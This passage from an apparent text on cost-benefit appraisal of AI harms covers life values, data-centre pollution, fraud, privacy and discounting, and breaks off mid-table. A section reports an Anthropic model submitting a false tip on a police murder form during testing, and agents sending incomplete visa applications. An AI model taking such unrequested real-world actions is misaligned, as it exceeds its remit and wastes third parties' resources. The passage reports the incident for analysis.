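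Surveys avoid these problems because researchers can ask about exactly the risk they care about, but people handle tiny probabilities badly. A respondent who offers £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, and only £25 to remove one three times as large, has implied two different values for preventing one death, £2 million and about £830,000. *On the Contingent Valuation of Safety and the Safety of Contingent Valuation* (Beattie, Covey and colleagues, 1998) found this kind of insensitivity to the size of the risk among British respondents. Respondents also don't have to pay the amounts they offer.

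People spend real money on smoke alarms, cycle helmets and safer cars, but the prices don't show exactly how much they value their safety. Somebody who buys a £30 smoke alarm might have been willing to pay £300, so the price gives only a lower limit on what the alarm is worth to them. Part of that worth also comes from protecting furniture rather than people.

### Official values for deaths and injuries

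The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department raises this value every year in line with prices and real incomes. It was $9.1 million for 2012, so an analyst who copies a value from an old appraisal can understate harm by a third.

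In Britain, a minister's written answer in Hansard (2002) valued each death prevented at £1.14 million, in 2000 prices. The figure had reached about £1.7 million in 2012 prices and passed £2 million around 2020. The Department for Transport publishes the current values, by severity of casualty, in its *TAG data book*.

Both governments value injuries as a share of a death. The American shares reflect how much healthy life an injury of each grade destroys.

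| Injury, US scale | Share of the value of a death | Value, base year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.3% | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 4.7% | $667,000 |
| Serious | 10.5% | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 26.6% | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 59.3% | $8.42 million |

Britain values injuries in only two grades. A serious injury counts for about 11 per cent of a death, or roughly £190,000 in 2012 prices, and a slight one for just under 1 per cent, or roughly £15,000.

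The value placed on an injury matters a great deal for small machines that hurt many people slightly. The pavement robots in the earlier example caused 240 minor injuries. With each injury valued at £10,000, they left the town £0.3 million worse off overall. At the American value of about £33,000, the loss would be £5.8 million.

Americans are richer, and richer people pay more for safety. But American income per head is only perhaps 60 per cent higher than British, which cannot explain a gap of four or five times. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of method. The American department built its figure from nine wage studies. The British figure goes back to a 1990s survey of 167 people, in which Carthy, Chilton and colleagues (1999) asked what respondents would pay to avoid a specified injury, then what risk of death they would run to avoid the same injury, and multiplied through.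 Neither government is obviously right. An AI developer whose product could hurt people in both countries should therefore calculate the total with both values. (Whether people in poorer countries should get lower figures is a question of fairness more than of measurement.)

### Risks that somebody else imposes

All these methods measure what people pay to reduce a risk to themselves, often one they have some control over. A motorcyclist chooses the danger and enjoys the ride, while someone living next to a data centre's turbines has neither the choice nor the enjoyment, so it seems natural to value their risk more highly.

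The best-known evidence for this, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), is also the weakest. In it, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates from various activities with the benefits people got from them, and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. But the existing risks he looked at may reflect poor information or lack of political power as much as consent, and the voluntary activities differed from the involuntary ones in many other ways.

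When later researchers asked people directly, the gap was smaller. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, 1995) found that people valued preventing a death on the London Underground, where passengers have less control and hold the operator responsible, about 50 per cent more than preventing one on the roads. *Public Perceptions of Risk and Preference-Based Values of Safety* (Chilton, Covey and colleagues, 2002) compared roads with railways, fires at home and fires in public places, and found only small differences. Dread has influenced official practice more for cancer. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, valued preventing a cancer death at twice the standard figure for a road death.

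Asking neighbours what they would pay to remove a risk assumes that the operator is entitled to impose it. If the neighbours are entitled to clean air, the right question is how much compensation they would accept for losing it, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) found that the ratio of the amount demanded to the amount offered averaged about seven across 45 studies. Standard theory predicts almost no gap for tiny risks, so economists disagree about whether the ratio reflects real preferences or the way people answer surveys.

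Most guidance still applies one value to all deaths. The British department used the same £1.14 million for road and rail in 2002. The usual argument for a single value is that a fixed budget saves fewer people if some deaths count for more. With £12 million, a safety agency can prevent six deaths at £2 million each, or three deaths from a more dreaded cause at £4 million each. Exceptions are also hard to defend once other groups ask for their own. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure in 2024, but returned to a single value on 24 February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi's view that there was "no sound rationale" for the higher value for children.

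The budget argument is weaker for AI deployments than for road safety, because a developer considering a release is deciding whether to put strangers at risk for its own gain and its customers' benefit, not choosing which of two groups to rescue. Still, the survey evidence supports a multiplier between one and two far better than anything like Starr's thousand. A sensible compromise is to use the standard value in the main total and repeat the calculation with non-users' deaths and injuries counted double. For example, when the pavement robots hurt only a quarter as many people, doubling the value of those injuries cuts the town's gain from £1.5 million to £0.9 million, and the project still passes.

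### Noise, air pollution and carbon

Most appraisals take their pollution values from a published table. The standard source in Europe is the *Handbook on the External Costs of Transport* (2019), which the consultancy CE Delft led for the European Commission. It covers methods, input values such as the value of a statistical life, and ready-made costs for each kind of vehicle. Earlier editions appeared in 2008 and 2014. The 2019 edition is still the latest, and its values are in 2016 prices. A consortium is working on a successor, according to INFRAS's *External Costs* (2025). Lupu's *Comprehensive study on the internalisation of external costs in transport* gave the successor's base year as 2022.

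Researchers traditionally value noise using house prices. They compare similar homes with different noise levels and typically find that each extra decibel lowers the price by about half a per cent. If a data centre adds 5 decibels at 400 homes worth £300,000 each, every owner loses £7,500, for a total of £3 million. The method only captures harm that buyers notice, and few of them know that disturbed sleep raises the risk of heart disease.

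Health-based values start from an estimate of the health lost. The World Health Organization has treated a year of severely disturbed sleep as a loss of 0.07 years of healthy life. The UK government values a healthy year at £70,000 in 2020 prices, so the loss comes to £4,900 a year for each person affected.

Either method needs care when applied to data centres, because researchers developed them for cars, trains and aircraft. The usual European noise measure adds 5 decibels to evening noise and 10 to night noise, so fans that run at a steady 50 decibels all day and night score about 56. That adjustment makes sense for constant noise, but standard decibel readings give little weight to low frequencies, where much of the hum from cooling equipment lies. Nobody seems to have published a price for data-centre noise.

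For air pollution, analysts model once how emissions cause illness, value the resulting deaths and illness, and divide by the tonnes emitted. This gives a damage cost per tonne, which others can apply without running the models again. The damage cost depends heavily on where the pollution is emitted. In the European handbook, a tonne of fine particles from traffic costs roughly €380,000 in a large city and €70,000 in the countryside, because more people breathe it in the city. The values also change as the medical evidence does, and the Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* announces another update to the British values.

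A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but governments price it in two ways. A damage-based price, or social cost of carbon, is the total future harm one more tonne will do to harvests, health and property, discounted to the present. A target-based price is the cost of removing the last tonne needed to meet an emissions target. The UK government uses a target-based price, with a central value of £245 a tonne for 2021 in 2020 prices. The European handbook also uses one, at €100 a tonne.

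The right carbon price depends on whether the national emissions target is binding. If it is, an extra tonne from a data centre forces someone else to cut a tonne, so the price should be the cost of that cut. Without a binding target, the extra tonne adds to warming, and the price should reflect the damage it causes. Both methods have weaknesses, because a government can lower a target-based price by weakening its target, and a damage-based price depends on how much the analyst discounts harm to people not yet born.

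The choice of carbon price can greatly change an estimate of harm. Using a damage-based price of about $190 a tonne, Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that the electricity American data centres used in 2025 did $24.6 billion of damage, 80 per cent of it through greenhouse gases. With an earlier official estimate of about $50 a tonne, the total falls to $9.9 billion. Both totals include about $5 billion of damage from air pollution.

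### The health cost of data centres

These values fit pollution from data centres better than any other harm from AI, because engineers know what power stations emit and health researchers have studied the pollutants for decades.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Health-Informed Computing* by Han, Wu and colleagues, which first appeared in December 2024 as *The Unpaid Toll*. The researchers divided the American grid into 14 regions and attributed a share of each region's power-station emissions to data centres, equal to the data centres' share of the region's electricity use. They added emissions from backup diesel generators and entered the totals into COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). COBRA estimates how pollution spreads from county to county, how many people it makes ill or kills, and what that costs.

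The step from pollution to deaths uses a short formula:

extra deaths = usual deaths × (1 − e^(−β × extra pollution))

Here β is the response of mortality to one more microgram of fine particles per cubic metre of air. COBRA uses a low value of 0.0064 and a high value of 0.0113. In a city where 10,000 adults die in a normal year, an extra 0.05 micrograms per cubic metre, which no resident could detect, would cause between 3.2 and 5.7 more deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death, the annual cost is $45 million to $80 million.

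For the whole country, the latest version of the study gives these central estimates:

| | 2023 | 2028, low growth | 2028, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (terawatt-hours) | 176 | 325 | 580 |
| Deaths | 433 | 705 | 1,262 |
| Cost from backup generators ($ billion) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Cost from power stations ($ billion) | 6.2 | 10.8 | 19.3 |
| Total health cost ($ billion) | 6.7 | 11.7 | 20.9 |

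The first version forecast health costs of more than $20 billion a year by 2030, and compared them with the cost of pollution from all road traffic in California. The latest version forecasts the same total by 2028, but calls the national impact modest. Data centres accounted for 1.3 per cent of the health cost of burning fuel in American power stations, factories and buildings in 2023. The average household's share was about $47 a year, and the figure was about seven times as high in the worst-affected county.

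*Overestimating data center public health costs*, by Mytton, criticised the first version for assuming that backup generators emit 10 per cent of what their permits allow. Mytton took this to mean 36 days of running a year, roughly thirty times the normal amount, but seems to have misread the assumption, since a permit doesn't allow a generator to run all year. Virginia's generators emitted about 7 per cent of their permitted amount in 2023, so the assumption was too high by less than half, and it affects only the smallest part of the total. Mytton had a stronger objection to the electricity forecast, which came from a consultancy's unexplained "medium" scenario. The latest version uses a national laboratory's published range instead.

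In *A crash course on US air pollution*, Masley accepts that data centres can do serious local damage but thinks the study is easy to misread as evidence of a national crisis. By the estimate Masley uses, outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, so the 433 deaths in 2023 are about half a per cent of the total. This is a fair point about priorities, but it matters less in an appraisal, where 433 deaths have the same money value however many people die from other causes.

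Han and colleagues acknowledge a more serious weakness. COBRA's baseline emissions reflect the regulations in force in May 2018, and both the rules and the power stations have changed since. They also say their results are model estimates and that nobody should use them to support or oppose a particular project.

*Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent estimate somewhat higher than the 401 deaths that Han and colleagues attributed to power stations. Chen, Wang and colleagues simulated which power stations would run harder to meet demand from data centres, then traced the chemistry of the emissions through the atmosphere. They attributed 513 deaths to fine particles in 2023 and another 137 to ozone.

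Part of the gap may come from using average emission factors. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that an average factor describes the whole mix of generation, while a marginal factor describes what changes when demand rises. Suppose a region gets 60 per cent of its power from nuclear, wind and solar plants that already run as much as they can. An average factor attributes 40 per cent of a fossil plant's emissions to each extra unit of demand, although a fossil plant has to supply all of it. An appraisal of a new deployment needs the marginal factor, at least until somebody builds new plants to meet the extra demand, but Muller also used averages.

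Muller's total is nearly 10 cents of damage per kilowatt-hour, four fifths of it climate damage. The average commercial electricity price is 13 cents. A company could add the damage to its electricity bill and see whether a large model is still worth running. Muller made a rough version of this comparison for the whole economy and estimated that, if AI raises American output by 0.5 per cent, the damage from its electricity use equals about 2.4 per cent of the gain.

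The amounts will grow with demand. Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, Enlit World, April 2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that their use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable). At Muller's average rate, the extra electricity would cause about $50 billion of damage a year, or $20 billion with the lower carbon price. Both figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because they apply the American power mix and American life values to the whole world.

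### One fleet of gas turbines

A national average is little help in deciding about a single site, especially one that doesn't rely on the grid. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers install their own gas turbines. EESI's *Data Centers Are Hotbeds of Health Risks* points out that these turbines run around the clock, unlike emergency generators.

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, studied the gas turbines that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The turbines are in Mississippi, near the Tennessee border, and the state lets them run as temporary mobile equipment, without the emission limits of a power-station permit. From April to July 2026, satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines were about 50% higher than in the same months of the previous two years. None of 656 urban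 locations across the country had shown so unusual an increase in any year since 2020.

The researchers estimated from the fleet's equipment and running hours that it emits about 1,900 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. These turn into fine particles downwind and cause about 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million in 2019 dollars, or roughly $26,000 per tonne and $11 million per death. A second air-quality model gave 6.0 deaths, and a more recent study of how people respond to pollution raised the main estimate to 8.5. These figures leave out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that the turbines emit directly.

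The added harm from the turbines also depends on the baseline. Per unit of electricity, their nitrogen oxides do 3.6 times as much harm as those from the regional grid. Once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, the turbines and the grid do about equal harm, because the grid still burns coal. The turbines therefore add little to the total harm from air pollution compared with a data centre on grid power, although they move some of it to different people. If the baseline is no data centre, all the harm from the turbines' air pollution counts as added.

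Nearly all the deaths come from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a treatment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Fitting it to every turbine that lacks it would prevent about 88 per cent of the deaths. Whether the benefits exceed the cost depends on the period and the victims the analyst counts. For a new turbine, the health benefits are 1.49 to 1.62 times the cost over thirty years if victims in every state are included. Over a single year, about as long as most of the turbines have permission to stay, the ratio is 0.18. If Mississippi counted only its own residents, who suffer 18 per cent of the deaths, the ratio would be below 0.3 even over thirty years. The EPA put no money value on these health benefits when it set its 2026 turbine standards.

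The value assigned to a statistical life can also reverse the result. If Qiang and colleagues had used a figure close to the British one, about a quarter of theirs, the thirty-year ratio would have fallen to about 0.4. An analyst would then advise against the treatment even after counting every victim in every state.

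## Valuing AI harms that have no established price

Government tables list prices for a broken leg or a tonne of nitrogen oxides, but not for a leaked medical record, a cloned voice or a false accusation of benefit fraud. An analyst has to estimate these values from whatever evidence exists. The UK government tells officials to start with market prices where they exist, then look for prices that other researchers have established, then infer values from people's behaviour. Officials should ask people what they would pay only if there is no robust evidence from behaviour.

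| Harm | Method to try first | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Recorded damage: repairs and lost output | Losses passed on to suppliers, customers and patients |
| Fraud | Money lost, or the fall in victims' wellbeing | Victims who never report it |
| Privacy loss | Choices and surveys | Nothing in principle, but the answers are unstable |
| False or synthetic content | Cost of detecting and correcting it | Doubt about genuine content |
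| Wrongful decisions | Lost income, appeals and compensation | The wrong itself |
| Wasted time in public services | Hours multiplied by full staff cost | What staff would otherwise have done |

### Cyberattacks and fraud

In the earlier example, a hypothetical AI agent caused 1,980 extra intrusions a year against non-users, with £20,000 as a placeholder for the loss from each. Two surveys from 2025 show how much the estimated total loss depends on that placeholder.

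IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) draws on interviews with staff at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, and prices each organisation's response. The average was $4.44 million, down from the $4.88 million for 2024 that Choi cites. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2025) sampled about 2,200 businesses at random and asked those that had suffered a breach or attack what the most disruptive one had cost. The average was £1,600. The agent's extra intrusions cost £3.2 million a year at the British average and about £6.5 billion a year at IBM's.

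Both surveys may be accurate for the incidents they measured. IBM's organisations had lost thousands of records each, while many of the British businesses had only received a fraudulent email. An intrusion by an AI agent is worse than an unwanted email but usually much less serious than the breaches IBM studies, so the analyst needs to know how common mild and severe cases are more than either survey's average. I would not trust an average here without the distribution behind it. Suppose 90 per cent of intrusions cost £5,000, 9 per cent cost £100,000 and 1 per cent cost £3.3 million. The average is then £46,500, and the rarest cases account for 71 per cent of it.

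IBM's figure also includes $1.38 million of lost business. If the customers went to a competitor, much of that is a transfer. And neither survey covers the people whose records leaked or the firms that depended on the victim. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyberattacks by their economic damage, estimated in October 2025 that the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. It modelled the weeks of lost production and followed them through to suppliers and dealers. Only a little over half of the loss fell on the carmaker itself, so a count of the victim's own costs would have missed nearly half the damage. (Nobody has attributed that attack to an AI system. It is useful here for the ratio.)

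The British Home Office estimated in 2018 that one fraud against an individual cost society £1,290, including emotional harm and the cost of policing. The estimate predates cheap voice cloning, and it would need to be higher for a mix of frauds with larger losses per victim.

Analysts can instead use wellbeing valuation, which compares how satisfied victims and similar non-victims are with their lives and converts the difference into money. The UK government's unit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. Government guidance valued it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so a fraud that lowers a victim's satisfaction by 0.2 points for a year costs £2,600. *Scams and subjective wellbeing* (2021), by the consumer organisation Which?, applied a similar method to the Crime Survey for England and Wales and put the harm at £2,509 a year for each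 victim, and £3,684 for victims of online fraud.

These numbers have two weaknesses. Fraudsters may pick people who are already lonely or unwell, so the wellbeing loss measured by the survey may include unhappiness that came before the fraud. It also includes unhappiness about losing money, so adding the stolen sum to it counts part of the harm twice.

### Privacy, false content and wrongful decisions

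People put very different values on privacy depending on how researchers ask. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein, in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019), surveyed about 2,400 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to give up that privacy.

The problem remains when researchers observe people's choices. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein offered shoppers a choice between an anonymous $10 gift card and a $12 card that would link purchases to their names. Of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52 per cent kept it, but only 10 per cent of those who started with the $12 card gave up the extra $2 to become anonymous. Non-users are closer to the first group, since they have their privacy until somebody else's system takes it. That favours the higher,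 compensation-based values, though I doubt that people would still ask for $80 a month if the offer were real.

For false and synthetic content, the most usable evidence of harm is what people spend to avoid or repair the damage. For example, a bank may replace voice recognition with another security check, or a newspaper may hire staff to verify videos. Voluntary spending is only a lower limit on the harm people fear, and spending required by a law or an insurer may exceed that harm. Neither figure includes the harm to people who believed the false content or to those who stopped believing genuine content.

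Attempts to put a total price on these harms are unconvincing. A 2019 report by the economist Roberto Cavazos and the security company CHEQ put the worldwide cost of fake news at $78 billion a year. Half of that was stock market losses, which are often gains for other investors.

Wrongful decisions leave better records, because victims appeal and governments sometimes pay. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' averaged yearly income with what they had reported each fortnight, and unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people. It used crude automation rather than AI, but an AI system that checks claims could fail in the same way. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in 2020 and another A$475 million in 2025, on top of refunds, or about A$1,350 per person in total. That average is a poor measure of the harm, because a settlement also reflects what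 lawyers on each side expected a court to do. It also combines very different losses, such as those of someone who repaid a false debt of A$200 and someone who lost a home.

### Borrowing a value from another setting

Most analysts won't have the time or budget for a new study, so they will borrow prices from existing ones. The Greater Manchester Combined Authority publishes a database of more than 1,100 unit costs for things like crimes and hospital visits. The UK government recommends this database to its officials, but also warns them to check the studies behind any borrowed price, since the original setting may differ a lot from their own.

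Environmental economists have tested how accurate borrowed values are. They take a place where a study already exists, predict its result from studies done elsewhere, and compare the two. *What Can We Learn from Benefit Transfer Errors?* (Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, 2013) collected 1,071 such comparisons. The median error was 39 per cent and the mean was 172 per cent, so most borrowed values were tolerable, but a few were too inaccurate to use.

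Those researchers mostly applied values from one good to a similar one, such as from one lake to another. A stolen wallet and the misuse of someone's face are less alike, and nobody seems to have measured the error in using the price of one to value the other. Until somebody does, an analyst could reasonably halve and double any borrowed value and check whether the recommendation changes.

### A false tip to the police

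A small case shows how much of an AI system's harm can be priced. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page requesting information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form, indicating that it might know something about the case. The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

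Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Officials met the company the next day, and officers searched the tip records and found the submission. The department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

The staff time is easy to price. The UK government's rule is to price it at the full cost of employment, including wages, pensions and allowances. Suppose four officials spent two hours each in the meeting, two officers spent four hours each on the search, and the press office spent four hours on a statement. At $75 an hour, those 20 hours cost $1,500.

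Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", and $1,500 is consistent with that. But an appraisal happens before anyone knows whether the spam filter will work. If the filter had failed, two detectives might have spent two days on an invented witness, at a cost of $2,400. With a 10 per cent chance of failure, the expected cost is $240 per tip. That is small for one tip, but it would matter if thousands of customers' agents were filling in forms. Novaknown also reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Staff cost may also understate the loss, because the detectives would have been neglecting a real murder.

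Trust in the tip line is much harder to price. A witness who reads the news may wonder whether anyone will believe her message. If the department responds by demanding proof of identity, frightened witnesses may stay away. Suppose the line receives 1,000 genuine tips a year and one in 100 helps to solve a case. If a tenth of the witnesses stop writing, the department solves one fewer case each year. It could check that forecast by counting genuine tips before and after October. I know of no credible price for the harm that one more unsolved murder does to the victim's family or neighbourhood.

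The cost of avoiding the harm doesn't help us value it either. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which presumably makes some tests less realistic. But whatever the company loses by doing so reflects the value it places on its reputation and its relations with government as much as any harm in Philadelphia.

### What to do with the harms left over

The tip followed the order that British officials are supposed to use for every effect. They should put a money value on the effect if they can, give a number in another unit if they can't, and describe it in words only if the evidence supports neither. They should spend most effort on the effects likely to determine the choice between options. Staff time in Philadelphia was the easiest effect to price and probably the least important.

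Some organisations score such harms instead of pricing them. A framework from SCSP, an American research group on technology policy, has assessors rate privacy loss, loss of liberty, manipulation and other harms from 1 to 5. A system gets a 5 for privacy if it does not meet conditions of data privacy and security, so the score mostly rates its safeguards. A careless system holding the records of 1,000 people could get the same score as an equally careless one holding the records of 10 million. The scores are therefore useful as a checklist but a bad substitute for counting the people affected.

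A switching value makes better use of a count. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots films everyone it passes, its priced effects show a net benefit of £40 million over five years, and 2 million people lose some privacy. Then:

£40 million ÷ 2 million people = £20 per person

If the loss of privacy is worse than losing £20 per person, the robots do more harm than good. Applying this test only requires judging whether the harm is above or below £20, not knowing its exact value. The UK government expects officials to explain that judgement using past evidence.

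The evidence is mixed. Winegar and Sunstein's lower figure, $5 a month, comes to $300 over five years. Their respondents were thinking about their data in general, and a few seconds of street video is a small part of that, but even a tenth of $300 is slightly more than £20. The gift-card shoppers, however, were divided over $2. An honest appraiser would report that the case for the robots depends on a value nobody knows well, and would look for a cheaper solution, such as blurring faces before the robots store the video.

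Analysts can also misuse switching values by testing unpriced harms one at a time. Each harm might look too small to cancel the £40 million, but together they could. Suppose the robots' footage also leads to 500 false reports to the police. If each report costs its victim £20,000, the total is £10 million. That leaves £30 million, so the switching value for privacy falls to £15.

### Whether some harms should have a price at all

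The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, and that a price suits only some of those ways. It can suit a commodity, which we use, but not the respect we owe a person, and someone who asks how much that respect is worth has misunderstood it. She also objects to inferring values from choices people make under pressure, such as taking a dangerous job to feed a family. Somebody who clicks "agree" to reach a doctor's website likewise reveals very little about the value of privacy.

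Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that cost-benefit analysis can neglect harms to health and nature because, unlike costs to industry, they often have no number attached, and busy decision-makers treat a missing number as zero. With Rachel Massey, they later applied cost-benefit analysis to some famous American decisions and concluded that in the early 1970s it would have weighed against taking lead out of petrol, because researchers had not yet quantified most of the damage. This should worry anyone appraising AI, where the evidence is even newer. But the example also counts against their argument, because by 1985 the evidence had improved and an official cost-benefit analysis helped to justify removing nearly all the remaining lead.

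The best-known reply comes from Sunstein, who reviewed regulations for the Obama White House. He argues, for instance in *Valuing Life* (2014), that any decision about how much protection to buy implies a price, even if no one writes it down. The UK government similarly says that leaving deaths unvalued "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value".

Suppose a public body uses AI to look for fraud in benefit claims, and this would lead to 50 false accusations a year. Having a caseworker review all 5,000 flagged claims at £60 each would cost £300,000 and prevent 40 of the false accusations. A further review costing £2 million would prevent the other ten. If the body pays for the first review but not the second, it has acted as though preventing one false accusation is worth at least £7,500 but less than £200,000, even if its managers believe that justice has no price.

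I think Sunstein is right that the range exists, but that doesn't mean the managers should start from a price. The implied figure may reflect a tight budget or ignorance. The managers can also compare costs of £7,500 and £200,000 per accusation prevented without putting a money value on an accusation. British officials call this cost-effectiveness analysis and use it when they cannot value the main benefit in money.

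Sunstein accepts that some values are hard to price, and recommends using switching values for them (known in the US as break-even analysis). In 2010 the US Department of Justice used one for a rule that gave wheelchair users more room in public toilets. The rule's cost exceeded its priced benefits, so the department calculated how much wheelchair users would have to value greater safety and independence, and freedom from humiliation, for the rule to break even. The answer was less than 5 cents a visit, and the department adopted the rule.

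Pricing works best for harms that are frequent, partial and repairable, such as stolen money, wasted hours and servers that have to be rebuilt. Money can mostly compensate the victims, and refusing to price these harms would make them easier to ignore. Small losses of privacy spread over millions of people probably belong in this group too, with a switching value in place of a price.

The objectors have a stronger case when a harm violates someone's rights, because adding up gains and losses lets small gains to many people outweigh a grave wrong to a few. If the fraud checker saves 2 million claimants £5 each in time and trouble, the £10 million gain offsets all 50 false accusations unless each is valued at more than £200,000, whether or not the accused got a hearing. Discrimination is a worse problem, because a landlord may be willing to pay to screen out tenants of one race, and an analyst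 who includes that willingness to pay counts the wrong as a benefit. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) favour taxing AI for many of its side effects, but even they think privacy loss and discrimination may be poor candidates.

It makes more sense to rule out options that cause these harms before adding up costs and benefits, much as British officials drop options that fail to meet a project's basic objectives. The appraisal would then compare only versions of the fraud checker that offer every accused person a hearing before a human.

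However, a filter like that can't demand that nobody is ever wronged. Human caseworkers also make false accusations, and a benefits office couldn't operate under a rule against any risk of one. The filter has to apply to things the public body controls, such as whether people can see the evidence against them and appeal. The remaining errors go back into the appraisal as a count, compared with the number caseworkers would have made.

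## Choosing a discount rate

Discounting gives a fraud in 2056 less weight than one in 2027, even if both do the same damage. The analyst divides harm in year t by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate, as in the formula for net present value.

The table shows the present value of £100 million of harm at four rates that governments have used.

| Discount rate | Harm in 2 years | Harm in 30 years |
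|---|---|---|
| 7% | £87 million | £13 million |
| 3.5% | £93 million | £36 million |
| 3% | £94 million | £41 million |
| 1.5% | £97 million | £64 million |

Most fraud and intrusions would happen within a few years of a deployment, so the choice among these rates changes the total harm from them only slightly. The choice matters much more for harm that outlasts the product, such as warming from a data centre's emissions or misuse of a model whose weights stay in circulation.

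### Early benefits and late harms

Suppose a developer publishes a model that brings the developer and its customers £20 million a year for five years, until better models replace it. Meanwhile, manufacturers build the model into cheap equipment that nobody updates. Attackers learn to exploit it, and from year 11 to year 20 non-users lose £15 million a year more than they would have otherwise. Without discounting, the harm is £150 million and the benefit is £100 million.

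| Discount rate | Benefits (£ million) | Harm (£ million) | Net present value (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 82.0 | 53.6 | +28.4 |
| 3.5% | 90.3 | 88.4 | +1.9 |
| 3% | 91.6 | 95.2 | −3.6 |
| 1.5% | 95.7 | 119.2 | −23.5 |

The release breaks even at a discount rate of about 3.3 per cent. The UK government cut its standard rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent in autumn 2026, and that change alone would reverse the recommendation.

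A high discount rate favours release only when the benefits come before the harms. If a driverless taxi fleet causes extra crashes in its early years and prevents a larger number later, a high rate weakens the case for releasing it.

Analysts can also miss late harm by choosing too short an appraisal period. The foreword to Oxera's *Discount rates and appraisal periods* (2026), by the chief economist of Britain's financial regulator, says that appraisals at the regulator and at other UK regulators and departments typically cover ten years. A ten-year appraisal of the model would include all of the benefit and none of the harm, whatever the discount rate.

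Some prices taken from other sources already include a discount rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $340 at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, $190 at 2 per cent and $120 at 2.5 per cent. An analyst who uses the $190 figure and discounts everything else at 7 per cent gives future harm from warming far more weight than future harm from fraud, probably unintentionally.

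### Two ways to derive a rate

The first approach, social time preference, asks how much a society should value a pound later compared with a pound now. People in 2056 will probably be richer than people today, and an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. A government that gives up a pound today should therefore want more than a pound back. It may also decide that wellbeing counts for less simply because it comes later. The economist Frank Ramsey worked out the underlying mathematics in 1928, and economists now write the rule as:

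r = δ + μ × g

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the yearly percentage by which later wellbeing counts for less, and g is the growth rate of consumption per head. μ (mu) measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. If μ is 1, a person with 1 per cent more to spend gets about 1 per cent less out of an extra pound.

If pure time preference (δ) is 0.5 per cent a year, the elasticity of marginal utility (μ) is 1.25 and consumption per person grows by 1.5 per cent a year (g), the discount rate (r) is about 2.4 per cent. After 30 years of 1.5 per cent growth, people are 56 per cent richer, so an extra pound is worth as much to them as 57p is to people today. Pure time preference lowers this to 49p.

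The second approach uses the opportunity cost of capital, the return that money would earn in its best alternative use. Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million today and prevents £100 million of harm in 30 years. If private investments earn 7 per cent a year, the £20 million would grow to £152 million over that time. That would be enough to compensate every victim and leave £52 million over, so on this view the safeguard is not worth its cost.

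The argument holds only if somebody really invests the £20 million and pays the victims. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit raised this objection in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). A developer that skips a safeguard will normally spend the money on its business or pay it to shareholders, and strangers whom its model harms in 2056 will have no claim on the proceeds. The argument also assumes that money can make up for the harm, which is doubtful for a death. Opportunity cost is still useful for comparing ways of funding the same protection, but it's a poor reason to count a stranger's injury at an eighth of its size.

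### The British review of 2026

Britain based its rate on opportunity cost until 2003, when HM Treasury, the finance ministry, switched to social time preference and a rate of 3.5 per cent. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, found the growth assumption out of date because it reflected the years from 1949 to 1999. They proposed these changes:

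| Component | Old value | Proposed value |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
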